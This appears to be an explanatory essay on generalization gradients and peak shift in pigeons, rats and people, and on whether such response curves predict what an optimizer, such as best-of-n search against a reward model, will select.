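# Whether generalization gradients predict what an optimizer will select

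## Response curves, optimizers and the inference from one to the other

In the psychology of learning, a generalization gradient is a curve that shows how strongly an animal or a person responds to a range of similar stimuli after training on one or two of them. The stimuli differ along one property, such as the colour of a light or the pitch of a tone. The height of the curve at each value is the response strength, measured by how much, how fast or how often the subject responds. The curve often peaks at the stimulus that earned the reward, but after some kinds of training it peaks at one the subject never encountered during training.

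This matters outside animal learning because engineers now build systems that do something loosely similar. They train a program on examples until it can score any new item, then use another process to search for the highest-scoring item. If learned curves tend to peak outside the examples, the search may end up outside them too, perhaps far outside, but reaching that conclusion takes more steps than it seems to.

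### Measuring a gradient

Much of the modern work on gradients builds on an experiment that Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published in 1956. They trained hungry pigeons to peck at a small disc, called a key, lit from behind by light of a single wavelength. To a human eye, light of 550 nanometres (nm) looks green and light of 580 nm looks yellow. Once a bird pecked steadily at its own colour for occasional grain, the experimenters stopped the grain, lit the key with other wavelengths one at a time, and counted the pecks at each. *Experiments in Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1958) reported that the birds also pecked at the new colours, at a rate that fell in proportion to the difference from the training wavelength.

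Experimenters withhold grain during the test because rewarding a peck at a new colour would teach the bird something about that colour. But a bird that gets no grain may soon stop pecking, so they reward it only intermittently during training to get it used to going unrewarded. Collins, in *Generalization and Decision Theory*, a dissertation from the 1970s, credits intermittent reward with making repeated testing possible, and adds that the curves kept essentially the same shape through long unrewarded tests. The curves also appeared in individual birds, which answered an earlier complaint that smooth gradients were a by-product of averaging over groups.

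Another old complaint was that a gradient shows only confusion, and that the bird pecks at 560 nm because it cannot tell that colour from 550 nm. But Dunsmoor and LaBar (2013) point out that colour gradients ran across boundaries where the colours are easy to tell apart, such as the one between blue and green.

A point halfway up a generalization gradient can mean that the subject treats the stimulus as the rewarded one about half the time, rather than responding to it steadily at half strength. Collins describes a 1964 experiment by Migler in which rats learned to respond at once after fast clicks and to wait at least six seconds after slow ones. At click rates in between, the average delay was also in between, as in a smooth gradient. But each individual delay was either one or two seconds or six or seven, and only the mix of short and long delays changed with the click rate. Collins found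 much the same in pigeons pecking at colours. Their momentary rate of pecking hardly varied from one colour to the next, but the share of the time they spent pecking in the way they had learned for the rewarded colour did vary.

### Hanson's experiment

Guttman and Kalish had trained each bird on one colour. H. M. Hanson asked what happens to the curve when training includes a second colour that is never rewarded. Psychologists call the rewarded stimulus S+ and the unrewarded one S−. Livesey and McLaren (2009) trace Hanson's work to a first report in 1957, but most later authors cite the 1959 publication.

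Hanson trained every pigeon with an S+ of 550 nm. Four groups, 24 birds in all, also learned to stop pecking at an S−, which was 555 nm for one group and 560, 570 and 590 nm for the others. A control group trained with the S+ alone. Hanson then showed the birds 13 wavelengths and counted pecks.

The control group's curve peaked at the S+, but *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* (Gray, 1970) reports that the average curve of each of the other four groups peaked at 540 nm, 10 nm from the S+ on the side away from the S−. Individually, 21 of the 24 birds showed this displacement. The displaced curves did come down again. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) notes that responding usually declines for stimuli that differ enough from the ones used in training. Hanson named the effect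 peak shift: after training with an S+ and an S−, the strongest response falls on an untrained stimulus on the side of the S+ away from the S−.

Hanson had expected this. Kenneth Spence's 1937 theory, which subtracts a dip centred on the S− from a hill centred on the S+, predicted that the curve would be steeper near the S−, that its peak would move away from the S−, and that it would fall to zero at the S− once a bird had fully learned the discrimination. The results matched all of these predictions, though Gray remarks that the last is close to a tautology, since a bird that has fully learned not to peck at a colour does not peck at it.

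The theory also implied that a closer S− should push the peak further, but commentators disagree about whether it did. Hanson thought the data supported this prediction. So do Ghirlanda and Enquist, who in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* replot the four curves next to their own model, in which the peak shifts further as the S− gets closer. Gray objects that all four average curves peaked at 540 nm. Both readings are possible because the highest point of such a curve can only fall on a wavelength that the experimenter showed. Hanson's 13 test wavelengths did not even include the 555 nm that served as one group's S−, so the test could easily have missed a difference of a few nanometres between groups. The evidence that the peak moved is secure, but this test could not settle how the distance depends on the S−.

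The theory predicted lower peaks as the S− came closer to the S+, because the inhibition around a nearby S− should subtract more from the excitation around the S+. The peaks did not follow that pattern. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reports that, in the wider literature, the peak on a dimension like wavelength is usually not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus. The peak can therefore shift to a new stimulus without a large change in how much the subject responds.

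Not every pair of S+ and S− produces a peak shift. Gray describes work by Terrace in which pigeons that hardly pecked at the S− while learning the discrimination showed no shift. Terrace also found that the shift faded with practice. All four birds showed it after 30 training sessions, but only two did after 45 and one after 60. Gray then tried to reproduce Hanson's result using tilted lines instead of colours. The S+ was a vertical line and the S− leaned 30, 45 or 60 degrees to the right, with five birds in each group. None of the birds showed a peak shift. Other experimenters had found peak shift with tilted lines, so Gray's failure does not show that the effect is limited to colour, but Gray makes the fair point that journals seldom print negative results and that nobody knew how many there were.

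### From curves to searches

A generalization gradient is one view of a score function, a rule that gives every option a number. Ghirlanda and Enquist's model, for example, measures how much a stimulus overlaps with the S+ in the sense receptors it excites, subtracts its overlap with the S−, and ranks stimuli by the difference. The model predicts a stronger response to a stimulus with a higher score. In other score functions, the options need not be stimuli and the rule need not model an animal.

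Suppose a café owner spends a summer recording customers' ratings of the lemonade. Every jug contains between 60 and 100 grams of sugar per litre. The owner then works out a formula that predicts the rating of any recipe. This formula is a score function. Plotting its predicted ratings against the amount of sugar, with the lemons held fixed, produces a gradient, which is a slice through the score function along one ingredient.

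An optimizer searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. Here it might be a spreadsheet tool that tries many recipes in the formula and reports the one with the highest predicted rating. The owner could instead mix ten jugs in the usual slapdash way, put each recipe through the formula, and serve the jug with the highest predicted rating. This method is called best-of-n, with n equal to ten here. It can only select a jug that the owner might have mixed anyway, whereas the spreadsheet tool can recommend a recipe as sweet as syrup if the predicted rating always rises with sweetness.

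In AI, the formula corresponds to a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons. People look at two outputs of another AI model and mark the better one, and the network learns to give scores that match their choices. Developers can then train the other model to produce outputs that score well, or they can leave it unchanged and use best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. The outputs the model would produce before any such optimization make up its base distribution, which corresponds to the café owner's slapdash mixing.

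The pigeon and the spreadsheet tool differ in who chooses the options. In the experiments above, a person chose the stimuli. Hanson picked 13 wavelengths and the apparatus presented them one at a time, so a pigeon could only vary how much it pecked at each. An optimizer finds options itself, without a short list that stops at a sensible place. It returns the option it selects, whereas the pigeon experiment yields a count of pecks for an option that someone else chose.

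Even in animal research, the choice of test stimuli can determine what an experimenter can observe. Some researchers gauge an animal's mood by training it with an S+ and an S−, then presenting a stimulus halfway between them. They take a response like the one to the S+ as a sign of optimism. Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, warn that peak shift may affect responses in these tasks, and suggest testing for this by adding stimuli from outside the interval between the S+ and the S−. A test confined to that interval would miss the displaced peak, which lies outside it.

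An optimizer's search may reach values that no one tested when measuring the gradient. It may also vary properties that the gradient leaves out. Hanson varied only wavelength. A search for the key light that a pigeon would peck most could change the light's brightness, size and flicker along with its colour, and a curve over wavelength contains no information about what happens when all of these change together.

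### The inference in six premises

The inference from a pigeon's displaced peak to an optimizer that picks an extreme depends on several premises. The reconstruction below makes explicit what the inference requires, but no particular author should be held to its wording or to all six of its parts.

1. Training leaves a response curve whose maximum lies outside the training range, the region of stimuli or outputs that the learner met in training.
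2. A stronger response means being chosen: the option that draws the strongest response when it appears alone is also the one that wins when many options compete.
3. The curve keeps rising. It is an open-ended gradient, which climbs to the edge of what anyone can present or produce, and has no interior peak, a highest point at a finite distance from training with lower scores beyond it.
4. The optimizer can reach the far region. Options with those extreme values exist, and the search is able to find or make them.
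5. Nothing holds it back, such as a penalty for moving away from the training range or a rule that ends the search early.
6. The trained agent itself searches this way, going through possible outcomes for the one that its own learned preferences score highest.

Stronger conclusions need more of these conditions. A displaced peak is enough to conclude that an optimizer will settle slightly outside its training range, provided that response strength carries over to choice and the search can move a short distance. Hanson's curves have the right shape for this claim, with a peak 10 nm out and lower responding beyond it. The claim that an optimizer will go to an extreme requires a curve that does not turn down, as Hanson's do, and a search that is able and free to follow it all the way. The two claims are easy to confuse because both kinds of curve have a maximum outside the training range.

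The claim that the agent itself is searching for a high score is a separate premise. When a developer runs best-of-n against a reward model, we know that something is searching over a learned score, because the developer set up the search. A pigeon that has learned to peck at green light has a response curve, but a record of its pecks doesn't show that it looks for the greenest light it can find. Anyone who wants to predict what a trained AI system will pursue on its own account, as Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky do, has to show that the system is more like the developer's search than like the pigeon.

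## Where the highest point of an animal's response curve lies

Two of the six premises concern only the shape of the curve. One is that its maximum lies outside the training range, and the other is that the curve keeps rising. Peak shift is direct evidence for the first. Whether it is relevant to the second depends on why the peak moves, which two theories of peak shift explain differently.

### Excitation minus inhibition

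In Spence's 1937 theory, the hill around the S+ is excitation produced by reward, and the dip around the S− is inhibition produced by nonreward. Both spread to similar stimuli and weaken as the stimuli become less similar. Spence also subtracted inhibition from excitation to explain transposition, in which an animal seems to choose by comparing stimuli. The National Academy of Sciences' *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024), a biographical memoir, describes these early papers as the start of Spence's main contribution to psychology.

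An example with numbers shows what the theory implies. Put the S+ at 0 and the S− at 1 on some scale of colour. Let both curves be Gaussian, the bell shape of the normal distribution, with a width (standard deviation) of 1. The excitation has a height of 1 and the inhibition a height of 0.6, so the net response to a stimulus at x is

R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.6 exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
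|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| −0.35 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0 (S+) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 (S−) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The net response is highest at about −0.35, on the side of the S+ away from the S−. Moving from 0 to −0.35 lowers excitation by only 0.06, because a bell curve is nearly flat at its top, but it lowers inhibition by 0.12, because the S+ is on the slope of the inhibition curve. The net response therefore rises from 0.64 to 0.70, or about 10%.

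A perfect optimizer searching this curve stops at −0.35, however long it runs, because every stimulus beyond that point scores lower. A careless search might overshoot and report −1, but a more thorough one would return to −0.35.

Other settings move the peak, though not by much. The displacement shrinks to about 0.13 with the S− at 2 and grows to about 0.39 with the S− at 0.5. With the S− back at 1 and the inhibition as tall as the excitation, the displacement is about 0.54. If the two curves have the same width and the inhibition is no taller than the excitation, the peak cannot lie more than one width from the S+. This is because a Gaussian is steepest one width from its centre and flattens out after that. More than one width beyond the S+, the excitation falls faster than the inhibition, whose centre is further away, so the net response falls.

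Spence's theory assumes the bell shape. This is reasonable for colour and pitch, where Ghirlanda and Enquist found in their 2003 review that Gaussians fit the data better than the exponential curves other researchers had often proposed. The evidence for simple subtraction is more mixed. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist cite experiments by Kalish and Guttman in which adding up separate gradients gave the wrong prediction for pigeons with two or three rewarded colours. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* reports that a sum of Gaussian excitation and inhibition only partly fitted the responses of ants that had learned to tell a rewarded odour from an unrewarded one.

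These failures cast more doubt on the exact position of the peak than on its existence. If excitation and inhibition both fall to zero far from the training stimuli, so does the difference between them, whatever their shapes. A curve that is positive at the S+ and falls to zero on both sides has its maximum somewhere in between.

### The overlap model

Ghirlanda and Enquist object that bell curves of this kind cannot be combined into a curve that rises all the way, even though experiments on loudness and brightness often produce such a curve. In their overlap model, published in 1999, the shape of the curve follows from how receptors work.

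Each stimulus becomes a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each receptor cell, which record how active the stimulus makes that cell. To find the overlap of two stimuli, multiply their numbers cell by cell and add up the products. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the lists that belong to the S+ and the S−, and a dot for the overlap. The score of a new stimulus s is

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻ = s·(s⁺ − s⁻)

The second form is easier to reason about. Each cell has a fixed weight, which is positive if the S+ excites that cell more than the S− does and negative if the S+ excites it less. The score is the weighted sum of the cells' activity.

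Now take the straight line that runs through the two training stimuli in this space of receptor activity. A stimulus on the line is s(x) = s⁻ + x(s⁺ − s⁻), so that x = 0 gives the S−, x = 1 gives the S+, and larger values of x lie beyond the S+. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

d(s(x)) = [s⁻ + x(s⁺ − s⁻)]·(s⁺ − s⁻) = ||s⁺ − s⁻||² x + s⁻·(s⁺ − s⁻)

The last term is a constant. ||s⁺ − s⁻||² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, which is positive whenever the stimuli differ. The score therefore rises at a steady rate as x increases, and it keeps rising past the S+ until the receptor cells reach their activity limits of 0 and 1.

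Suppose one cell responds to a tone and another to a background hum that never changes. The S− drives the two cells at 0.3 and 0.5, and the S+, which is louder, drives both at 0.5. Only the first cell distinguishes the stimuli, so the score is 0.2 times its activity. The score is 0.06 for the S−, 0.10 for the S+ and 0.20 for a tone loud enough to drive the cell to its maximum. An optimizer would turn up the volume until it reached that maximum, at x = 3.5. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it would do this even if a doubled score didn't mean twice as many responses.

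The same model produces an ordinary peak for colour. A colour receptor responds most to one wavelength and less to wavelengths on either side of it. As the test light moves away from the S+, the receptors that the S+ excited stop responding and others start. Those others hardly responded to either training stimulus, so their weights are close to zero and they add almost nothing to the score. If the receptors have Gaussian sensitivity and evenly spaced peak wavelengths, the overlap with each training colour is a Gaussian centred on that colour. The score is then one bell curve minus another, which is the shape Spence had assumed.

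One score function can thus have an interior peak along one property and none along another. In the model, doubling the activity of every cell doubles the score. A search that could adjust both wavelength and brightness would pick a colour slightly past the S+ and make it as bright as the receptors could register. Someone who had measured only the colour gradient would have predicted the colour but not the brightness.

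A response curve can also rise when the total amount of stimulation stays the same. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose an experiment with two white lamps. In the S+, the first lamp is dim and the second is bright, and the S− is the reverse, so the total light is the same in both. Test stimuli then exaggerate the contrast, with the first lamp dimmer still and the second brighter, and the model predicts that responding should keep increasing. The closest evidence they could find came from ringed plovers, shore birds that lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles. The birds preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white, which stand out more sharply from the nest. But the experimenters tried no other dummies, so the result doesn't show whether still greater contrast would have worked better, and Ghirlanda and Enquist call their interpretation provisional.

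### Rearranging stimulation and adding to it

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed generalization studies and divided stimulus properties into two kinds. Wavelength and pitch are rearrangement dimensions, because changing them redistributes a roughly constant amount of stimulation over the sense organs. Loudness, brightness and size are intensity dimensions, on which an increase adds stimulation. On rearrangement dimensions, gradients peak close to the familiar stimuli, with only the small gain in response already noted for wavelength. On intensity dimensions, the gradient is often monotonic (it only rises or only falls over the tested range), and some new stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than the familiar ones. The pattern held for both inherited and learned reactions in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals.

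The difference is awkward for any theory in which an animal responds to a new stimulus according to its similarity to an old one. Nothing is more similar to the S+ than the S+ itself, so after training on a single stimulus the response should weaken in every direction. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, concludes that this intuitive picture is hard to reconcile with the data on intensity. Kosaki and Pearce (2015), in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, describe a clear case in which rabbits that had learned to blink at a quiet tone blinked more strongly the louder the test tone was.

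With two training stimuli, the direction of the rise depends on which one was rewarded. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975), in *Some effects of response-independent reinforcement on auditory generalization gradients*, trained two groups of six rats to tell a sound of 78 decibels (dB) from one of 87 dB. As Ghirlanda and Enquist replot the results, responding rose from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whichever was louder. For rats whose rewarded sound was 78 dB, the curve rose towards quieter sounds. An optimizer that kept following that rise would end at silence, which is as much an extreme as the loudest possible noise.

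Fear produces similar curves. In *Auditory intensity generalization after CER differentiation training*, 32 rats learned to distinguish 50 dB from 70 dB white noise, and fear was measured by how much a noise reduced their food-seeking. Every gradient was monotonic, and noises louder than the danger signal reduced food-seeking more than the signal itself did.

As an example of an inherited reaction, Ghirlanda and Enquist cite Tinbergen's 1942 work on grayling butterflies. Male graylings chase passing females, and when Tinbergen showed them dummy females in different shades of grey, they pursued the darker ones more often. Similarly, when experimenters put two grey dummy eggs on the rim of a herring gull's nest, the gulls consistently preferred the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer a pure white dummy to darker ones.

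The gull results illustrate a general problem with monotonic curves, which is that they cover only the stimuli tested, and responding might peak beyond them. Ernst, Engberg and Thomas (1971) tested this in *On the Form of Stimulus Generalization Curves for Visual Intensity*. They rewarded twelve pigeons for pecking at one brightness of a coloured light (the S+) and not at another (the S−). All twelve then responded most to a brightness on the far side of the S+ from the S−. Six birds saw only three test values beyond the S+. Four of them had peaked curves, and two responded most to the most extreme value. The other six saw a wider range, and all their curves peaked inside it. Ernst and colleagues concluded that brightness gives the same peaked form as wavelength when the test range is wide enough.

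The same seems to hold for size. Kosaki and Pearce had rats swim in a square pool with walls 141 cm long, where a hidden platform lay beside a black panel on the wall. Rats trained with a 50 cm panel later spent more time near a 100 cm panel than near the familiar one. Rats trained with a 25 cm panel also searched more beside a panel twice as long, but showed no significant preference for one four times as long. Kosaki and Pearce suggest that the blank walls, which never had a platform beside them, acted as an S− of zero length. Spence's subtraction would then predict that responding rises and then falls as panels get longer. They advise caution about this explanation because they had no separate evidence that the blank walls inhibited searching.

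Most sensory neurons respond more strongly as a stimulus becomes more intense, but an animal may still respond specifically to a middling intensity, by instinct or by learning. *A model for non-monotonic intensity coding* (Nehrkorn, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2015) starts from this observation. Ghirlanda and Enquist allow for something like this. Their straight-line prediction covers an idealized animal in which only the S+ and the S− matter, and they note that a real animal comes to the test with many other experiences.

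The intensity data are therefore good evidence that curves can rise well past the training range, and weaker evidence that they never turn down. A monotonic curve shows that no peak lies inside the tested range. An optimizer that can search only that range will go to its edge, but the curve doesn't show what an optimizer will select if it can search further.

### The same training can produce either shape

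So far, the curve's shape has depended on the kind of property the experimenter varied. In people, it can also depend on how they think about the task, so the curve can change shape without further training.

Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, taught 32 students to press one key for one shade of green and another key for a slightly bluer shade. To make the shades hard to compare, they separated the coloured squares with an unrelated task involving patterns of shapes. By the end of training, the students were right only about two thirds of the time. They then judged 15 hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue, six times each without feedback. Since each training colour was the S− for the other colour's key, Livesey and McLaren combined the two halves of the range and plotted accuracy against distance from the nearer training colour.

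In the first third of the test, accuracy peaked three steps out and had fallen significantly by the sixth and last step. By the final third, the fall had disappeared and accuracy generally rose with distance. The students had received no new information about which key was right, but they had seen the whole range of colours. Livesey and McLaren think this showed them a rule, such as "bluer means left".

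A second experiment checked this by asking people afterwards whether they had noticed how the training colours differed. Of the 74 students who had learned the task well enough to be included, the 42 who could describe the difference had monotonic curves from the start of the test, while the other 32 began with a peak shift and lost it as the test went on. Livesey and McLaren take this as a sign of two processes, with responses based on physical similarity giving way to a verbal rule. They considered other explanations for the first experiment, such as that people already had the rule but hesitated to apply it to unfamiliar colours. The difference between the two groups favours their own account, but the questionnaire came after the test, and people may have overstated what they noticed during training.

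Even a rule can fail when the stimuli change enough. Livesey and McLaren deliberately ended their range at colours that people would still call yellowish or bluish. If the range had extended to orange and purple, they would have expected rule users to become less accurate too, because "yellower" and "bluer" would no longer sort those colours.

Lee and Livesey then interfered with the rule during the test instead of during training. Their stimuli were imaginary artworks made of nine coloured circles, and the two artists' works differed slightly in the colour and size of the circles. They advised each person to attend to one of these properties. One group could use that property on every test trial, and the other on only half. The first group's accuracy rose with distance from the training stimuli. The second group's rose and then dipped, though the dip narrowly missed statistical significance.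 The shape of the second group's curve also varied with whether people had been able to use the rule on the previous trial.

Lee and Livesey also asked participants to rate how typical each picture was of the artist they had named. In the group that could always use the rule, people became more accurate as the pictures grew more extreme, yet rated those pictures as less typical, so they had not mistaken them for familiar ones. An optimizer's result therefore depends on which of these judgements it uses as the score. Searching for the picture that people most reliably assign to one artist would lead toward the extreme, while searching for the one they find most typical of that artist would stay near the training examples.

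When some people follow a rule and others go by similarity, their averaged response curve can peak where few of their individual curves do. For example, rule users might rate the S+ at 70, a stimulus a little beyond it at 85 and the furthest stimulus at 95, while people who go by similarity might rate the same three stimuli at 75, 70 and 20. The averages are 72.5, 77.5 and 57.5. The averaged curve shows a typical peak shift, although the rule users rate the furthest stimulus highest and the other group rates the S+ highest.

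In *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues (2024) found a mixture of this kind. Students learned that one colour on a 21-colour scale from green to blue often predicted an imaginary electric shock and that another never did. They then rated how likely a shock was for all 21 colours. A statistical model sorted 157 students by the shape of their curves: 69 had a curve that rose and levelled off, as it would if they were following a rule, 69 had one that rose and came down again, and 19 appeared to be guessing. Among the curves that came down, the estimated average peak was only about half a colour step past the S+ in the group with the easiest discrimination, and slightly on the other side of the S+ in the group with the hardest.

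The averaged curves also shifted less when the S− was closer to the S+, which is the opposite of what Spence's subtraction predicts. Studies with people have found both patterns, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. But if part of the averaged shift comes from mixing two kinds of responder, it need not follow a formula that describes one animal's excitation and inhibition.

Rules also matter in fear learning. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used real shocks and circles 5 to 12.5 cm across. A middle-sized circle signalled a likely shock, and some people also learned that either the smallest or the largest circle was safe. Among these people, those who reported following a linear rule expected a shock most strongly at the largest circle.

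Peak shift alone therefore supports only the prediction of a bounded displacement. Predicting that an optimizer will select an extreme requires evidence that responses keep rising across the whole range it can search. That evidence has to come from the particular learner whose scores the optimizer will use, so the averaged ratings from Lee and colleagues' students would not be enough. Three test values beyond the S+ would also be too few, since they made it look as though two of Ernst and colleagues' pigeons would always prefer a more extreme light.

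## Whether a stronger response to one stimulus means it will be chosen over another

The response curves so far come mostly from stimuli presented alone. Using them to predict what an optimizer will select requires assuming that the stimulus with the strongest response when presented alone will also be chosen over others.

Some experiments measure choice directly. Baerends and Drent recorded which of two dummy eggs a herring gull rolled into its nest first, and found that gulls tended to choose lighter grey eggs over darker ones. But such a test ranks only the eggs it includes. Predicting a choice between eggs that have never been paired requires a theory that assigns each egg a value.

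### Transposition and its reversal

Spence's theory gives each stimulus its own value, which is its excitation minus its inhibition, and Spence used it to explain a puzzling result about choice. *Transposition and Generalization on an Artificial Dimension* (Locke, Suret and McLaren, 2003) describes the experiment, which Wolfgang Köhler published in 1918. Chickens learned to choose a light card over a dark one. When Köhler then offered them the same light card and an even lighter one, they preferred the lighter one. Psychologists call this transposition. An animal that has learned to choose the lighter of two cards, for example, also chooses the lighter card from a new pair. Köhler took this as evidence that the chickens had learned the relation between the cards rather than one particular shade.

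Spence's explanation doesn't require the animal to learn a relation between the stimuli. In the earlier example, with the S+ at 0 and the S− at 1, the net response is 0.64 at the S+ and 0.69 at −0.5. An animal that picks whichever stimulus has the higher net response will pick −0.5 over the S+, just as the chickens picked the lighter card. If it then has to choose between −0.5 and −1, it will pick −0.5, because the net response at −1 is 0.53. An animal that had learned to choose the stimulus further from the S− would pick −1. Picking the stimulus nearer the S− is called transposition reversal, and it should appear once the test pair lies beyond the peak of the curve.

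The two accounts predict different outcomes for a search that repeatedly pairs the current winner with a stimulus slightly further from the S−. An animal that follows Spence's curve chooses the new stimulus until the winner is at about −0.35, then rejects the rest. An animal that always takes the more extreme of the two chooses the new stimulus every time, so the search ends only when the experimenter runs out of stimuli. Relational choice therefore has the same effect as an open-ended gradient, even if the animal's responses to single stimuli have an interior peak.

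In Spence's theory, as Kuenne (1946) describes it in *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior*, the choice between two stimuli depends on the difference between the net responses to them. An animal that has learned to choose a square of 160 square centimetres over one of 100 should also choose 256 over 160, and 100 over 62, but its preference for the larger square should fail for pairs further from the training sizes. Very far from those sizes, both net responses are close to zero, so the difference is too small to guide the choice, and the animal chooses based on something irrelevant, such as a habit of going left.

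Kuenne's review of earlier animal experiments found a decline of this kind. When rats and chimpanzees chose by size, their relational choices fell from well above chance towards chance as the test pair moved from one step to five steps away from the training pair. Each step multiplies both sizes by the ratio between the two training stimuli. When rats chose by brightness, their relational choices fell similarly over three steps, then levelled off or rose again.

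This is hard to explain with a purely relational account, because "larger" applies to any pair of squares, however big. It is weaker evidence for reversal, which would push relational choices below chance. But group averages could hide some reversals. If the peak differs between animals, the same pair may fall before the peak for some and beyond it for others, and their choices will average out near chance. Kuenne also expected the decline to disappear in children old enough to tell themselves "always the smaller one". Consistent with this, Livesey and McLaren's students kept improving with distance once they could describe the difference between the colours.

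### Comparing curves with choices

The direct way to test the premise is to measure an animal's responses to single stimuli, then see whether they predict its choices between pairs. Honig (1962) did this with pigeons and coloured lights in *Prediction of preference, transposition, and transposition-reversal from the generalization gradient*. Some birds learned with one colour at a time and others with both colours present. All were then tested on a mix of single lights and pairs. Their choices depended on the colours themselves and showed no sign of a learned relation, even in the birds trained with pairs. An earlier experiment by Honig had suggested the same, and a review abstract reposted by the Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, describes it as a case where the gradient successfully predicted transposition.

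Honig's 1962 result is what Spence's theory predicts, but the experiment's design may have made that result more likely. One later suggestion was that seeing single lights during the test stopped the birds from choosing by the relation between the lights. If so, measuring the curve caused the choices to agree with it.

Sachs (1969), in *Effects of stimulus comparison during discrimination training on subsequent transposition*, found a case where pigeons' choices between two angles didn't match their responses to each angle alone. Six pigeons earned grain for pecking at a 75-degree angle and none for pecking at a 90-degree angle. Three saw the two angles side by side. The other three saw each angle next to a circle, which taught them the same thing about each angle without letting them compare the two. Sachs then let all the birds choose between the 75-degree angle and a new 60-degree angle.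 Across the six birds, the new angle drew significantly more pecks. Yet when the angles appeared one at a time, only one bird's peak response was displaced from 75 degrees.

The birds that had seen the angles side by side also chose the new angle significantly more often than the others did, and their curves did not explain the difference. Six birds is a very small sample, though, and the disagreement between curves and choices shrank with further training. In a second round of tests, choices matched the curves with three exceptions. Four of the birds then trained with the angles one at a time, and after that their choices matched the curves completely. The curves therefore predicted choice best when the birds had trained with one stimulus at a time, which is also how the curves were measured.

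Other experiments suggest that training with pairs encourages relational choice. Baker and Lawrence reported in 1951 that rats trained on two circles together applied the relation to a new pair with few errors, whereas rats that had seen the circles separately tended weakly to choose by absolute size. Riley, Ring and Thomas found in 1960 that rats transposed between lights of different brightness after either kind of training, but more often after training with pairs. Adults who learn to pick out a line of a certain length show the same tendency.

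The number of training pairs also matters. In *Transposition in pigeons* (2005), Lazareva, Wasserman and Young taught pigeons to choose between circles of different sizes, using one, two or four pairs. Neither Spence's theory nor a relational account predicted the birds' later choices between new pairs. *Multiple-pair training enhances transposition in pigeons* (2008) compared one, two and three training pairs. Transposition became stronger as the number of pairs grew, although theoretical gradients implied that it should weaken. In *A three-component model of relational responding in the transposition paradigm*, Lazareva, Young and Wasserman concluded that pigeons' choices depend both on the history of reward for each stimulus and on the relation between the stimuli, which a curve measured one stimulus at a time does not capture.

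### Choice as a race

The premise is better supported in starlings choosing between sources of food. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, argue that these birds choose without comparing options. In their sequential choice model, each option prompts a response after a delay that varies from one encounter to the next. When two options appear together, both delays run just as they would if each option appeared alone, and the bird takes the option with the shorter delay.

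Suppose a starling takes 1, 3 or 11 seconds to peck a red key shown alone, and 2, 4 or 6 seconds to peck a green key shown alone, with each key's three times equally common. When both keys light up, there are nine equally likely combinations of times. Red is faster in five of them, so the bird chooses red 56% of the time.

Red wins this race even though the bird takes longer to peck at it on average, 5 seconds against 4 for green. A curve drawn from average delays would predict the wrong preferred key even if the race model were exactly right, because the prediction depends on the whole distribution of delays.

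The model also predicts that birds should respond faster when they have a choice. In the example, birds choose red only when its delay is 1 or 3 seconds, never when it is 11, so the average delay before a choice of red is 1.8 seconds instead of 5. By contrast, if birds stopped to compare the options, choosing should take longer.

The evidence for the model is good, at least for choices between food sources. Kacelnik and colleagues describe an experiment in which starlings learned about 15 pairs of options that differed in the amount of food, the delay before it arrived, or both. The model used how long the birds took to respond to each option alone to predict their choices, and it did so better than any other model the experimenters tried. Several laboratories have since reported similar success with other species and tasks.

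The evidence on speed is more mixed. *Choosing fast and simply*, which tested starlings with six options, found that the birds responded faster when choosing between options than when they encountered one alone. Kacelnik and colleagues count three other studies that found this and two that found no difference, including Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*. None of these studies found that choosing took longer.

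An option can produce a measurably stronger response and still have no measurable advantage in choice. Starlings responded faster to a fixed amount of food than to a variable one when each appeared alone, but their choices between the two did not differ significantly from chance. Kacelnik and colleagues think that response delays are the more sensitive measure. *Irrational choice and the value of information* reports a related argument, that delays in single encounters predict choices but choices do not predict the delays. This is plausible because a choice records only which option was taken.

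The starlings' preference for an option also depended on the other options in the setting where they had learned about it. In one setting, signals meant food after 5 or 10 seconds, and in another, after 10 or 20 seconds. The birds saw only one signal at a time. When later offered both 10-second signals together, they preferred the one from the setting where 10 seconds had been the shorter wait. Their pecking peaked at 10 seconds for both signals, so they had not misremembered the delays. In a further test, the birds showed no preference between a 10-second signal that had been the worse option in its setting and a 14-second signal that had been the better option in its own.

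A score learned from single encounters can therefore predict choice and still be a poor measure of what the options offer. An optimizer that searched for the signals starlings like best would partly be searching for signals that had appeared alongside worse options.

### Choice rules

How often each option is chosen depends on the choice rule, which turns scores into a selection, so even a perfect ranking of the options isn't enough to predict it. Four rules are common. In their formulas, a and b are the scores of options A and B.

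- **Proportional choice**, also called Luce's rule after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, gives each option a share equal to its part of the total score, so A wins with probability a/(a + b).
- **Softmax** puts the scores through an exponential first, so A wins with probability exp(βa)/(exp(βa) + exp(βb)). The number β sets how decisive the rule is. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and as β grows the higher score wins almost every time.
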